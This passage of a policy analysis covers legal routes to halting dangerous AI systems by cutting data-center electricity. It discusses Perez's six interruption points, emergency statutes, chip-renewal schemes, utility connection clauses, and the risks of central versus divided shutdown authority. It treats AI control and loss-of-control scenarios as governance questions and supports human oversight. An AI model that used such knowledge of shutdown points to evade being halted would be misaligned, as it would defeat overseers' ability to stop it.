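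Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. He says a utility or the data center typically controls the power supply. In his survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, no measure in force covered the servers, the chips or the power supply.

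He therefore wants emergency legislation for what he calls the infrastructure layer. It would let the agency that oversees an AI system order the companies controlling that layer to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires an incident to have already occurred.

Electricity is one of the six places he identifies, but it is unclear whether this emergency authority would cover it. He names compute providers, model-hosting services, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools as possible recipients of an order, but not utilities. That list is only illustrative, however, and he argues more generally that whoever controls any of the six places should have to maintain a shutdown capability and use it when ordered. Taken literally, that includes electricity suppliers. He does not discuss how such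 a duty would apply to cooperatives, city utilities or the separate Texas grid.

His safeguards would suit an electricity order well. Each order would give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and state the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Before deployment, a shared plan would bind everyone whose help a stop might require.

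Perez does not expect coordination to be easy even for a single agency, which would have to stay in contact with every site, act in the right order and check that each stop had worked. Splitting the job among several agencies would make it harder. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown, and Perez doubts that such dispersed authority would work in a real emergency.

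Some researchers would build the control into the chips instead of cutting the power. Under proposals that Perez discusses, a chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its permission to run. This would not require the utilities' cooperation and would work even at a site with its own power plant. But it would not work on existing chips that lack the necessary hardware.

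### Four ways to change the electricity rules

The options below are more specific to electricity than Perez's proposal, and the assessments are inferences from existing electricity law and contracts.

| Change | Who would have to adopt it | Sites it could cover | Could it compel an unwilling supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal statute for all electricity suppliers | Congress and the President | Existing and new sites nationwide | Yes |
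| A disconnection clause in connection agreements | Utilities and, in some cases, their regulators | Mainly new sites | Not by itself |
| An AI trigger for reliability coordinators | Probably Congress, followed by new federal rules | Sites that grid companies can isolate | Yes, if Congress made the instruction binding |
| Agreements and drills among states | Governors, state agencies and utilities | Sites in the participating states | Only where state law already allows it |

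#### A federal statute

A federal statute would remove the most obstacles. Existing federal emergency powers are tied mainly to the grid, so Congress would need to define an AI emergency separately. It could use section 215A as a model, which already covers city utilities and cooperatives. Congress would have to add local distribution lines and on-site power plants, and say clearly that the law applied inside ERCOT.

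To reduce the constitutional risk, the statute should give public and private suppliers the same duty to open a breaker. It could also protect them from lawsuits, specify who pays for damage, and require each supplier of a large AI site to identify in advance which breakers to open.

The statute would work best alongside a law on AI companies. Officials would normally first order the developer to stop, then the data center's operator, and turn to the electricity supplier only if those orders failed or there was no time to try them.

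Passing such a law would be difficult. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not change electricity law, has not left committee. A bill that also affected utilities in all 50 states would attract more opponents, including some who do not object to regulating AI.

#### Connection agreements

Utilities could add disconnection clauses to new agreements without waiting for Congress. NOVEC in northern Virginia can already disconnect a customer when an authority with jurisdiction orders it. A better clause would name the officials who could give the order and explain how the utility should verify it. It could also require the customer to shut down its own generators.

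The clause would mostly protect the utility from a claim that it broke its contract. It would not give a federal department power to issue the order. Developers might also choose utilities that did not insist on the clause. A state commission could prevent that among the utilities it regulates by requiring the clause in all their large-load agreements, but developers could still go to another state.

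#### Reliability coordinators

Reliability coordinators already give binding real-time instructions across many utilities, so officials could work through them instead of contacting each utility. A federal official, rather than the coordinators, should judge whether an AI is dangerous and send them that finding with a list of sites.

Congress would probably have to authorize this, and procedures would have to change so that the coordinator names a customer instead of a number of megawatts. Someone would also have to match each customer to the correct breakers beforehand. A coordinator could stagger the disconnections to keep the grid stable, which is a good reason to involve one even if the legal order goes to the utilities.

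Grid engineers may dislike the idea. Utilities follow a coordinator's instructions quickly because everyone understands that those instructions protect the grid. If coordinators also carried out national security orders, a utility might hesitate over an unusual instruction in a real grid emergency.

#### State agreements and drills

States could agree on how to recognize one another's emergency orders and whom to call at each utility. They could then hold drills and measure the time from a governor's decision to an open breaker. Texas would have a head start at its newer sites, where utilities must prepare curtailment equipment and procedures.

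Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. Perez's example is Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Internet companies and security firms formed a group to contain it, and one participant said the group could not force its members to do anything "because they'd quit." A group of states would have the same weakness if one governor decided that a halt would drive data centers away.

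Drills would be worth doing even if Congress passed a law. They would be relatively cheap and would show whether the contact lists and breaker diagrams were correct, without cutting power to anyone.

### The case for keeping authority divided

Fragmented jurisdiction would slow an unjustified halt as well as a justified one. A president could use national authority over data centers' electricity to punish an AI company for its politics or to help a competitor. If cutting the power requires a private utility, a city and a state commission to agree, one of them may refuse.

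Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to find that a covered incident had occurred and to report any order to Congress. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a commentary from the conservative site Townhall, therefore exaggerates when it describes the bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim." But the bill's definition of loss of control is loose enough that an official who wanted a pretext might find one.

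Officials can also make honest mistakes. In June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if the company was right, a single department interrupted a service for hundreds of millions of people over a minor problem. A mistaken order to cut power could do more damage, because many data centers also run services unrelated to the AI system.

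A central power to cut off AI sites could also attract criminals and foreign governments. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority "can be commandeered as easily as halted." With separate utilities, someone impersonating a federal official would have to fool each one, and a hacker could not disconnect every site from one control room.

Divided authority also lets a state act when the federal government does not. No federal law clearly authorizes an order to stop a running AI system, and the President's agreement with the six companies does not mention halting one. If the federal government ignored a real danger, a state such as Texas might still be able to use its own emergency powers to cut power to data centers within its borders. That could matter a great deal because data centers are concentrated in a few states.

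This could become more important if Congress limits state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. As Broadband Breakfast describes them, neither version takes away the states' authority over retail electricity. A state that could no longer regulate a developer's safety practices might still have some control over its power supply, although the developer would argue that the state was using that control to regulate AI.

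### Could a national law keep these protections?

Supporters of a national power can reply that the present division is a haphazard safeguard. Whether a site gets extra protection depends on who supplies its electricity, not on whether the order is justified. A frightened manager at a small cooperative might obey an unlawful order that a large utility's lawyers would reject.

Congress could provide better protection directly by requiring written evidence, the agreement of two officials from different departments, a short time limit and quick review by a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary only to consult other officials, so a determined Secretary could still act alone. Utilities could guard against impersonation by calling back on a known number and checking a code agreed in advance. These steps would delay an order by minutes, whereas a disagreement over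 jurisdiction could delay it by days.

Too much caution is also dangerous. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the emergency button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press such a button for no reason and injure riders. Divided authority over electricity makes a needless power cut less likely but increases the risk that nobody acts in time.

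The argument about states is harder to answer, because a federal procedure is no help if the President refuses to use it. But Congress could create a federal order that every electricity supplier must obey, while stating explicitly that governors and state commissions keep whatever emergency powers they already have. A state acting alone still could not fully stop a developer that can move its work elsewhere. Its action would be most useful against a training run too large to move quickly, because even a few days' interruption could give other governments time to respond.
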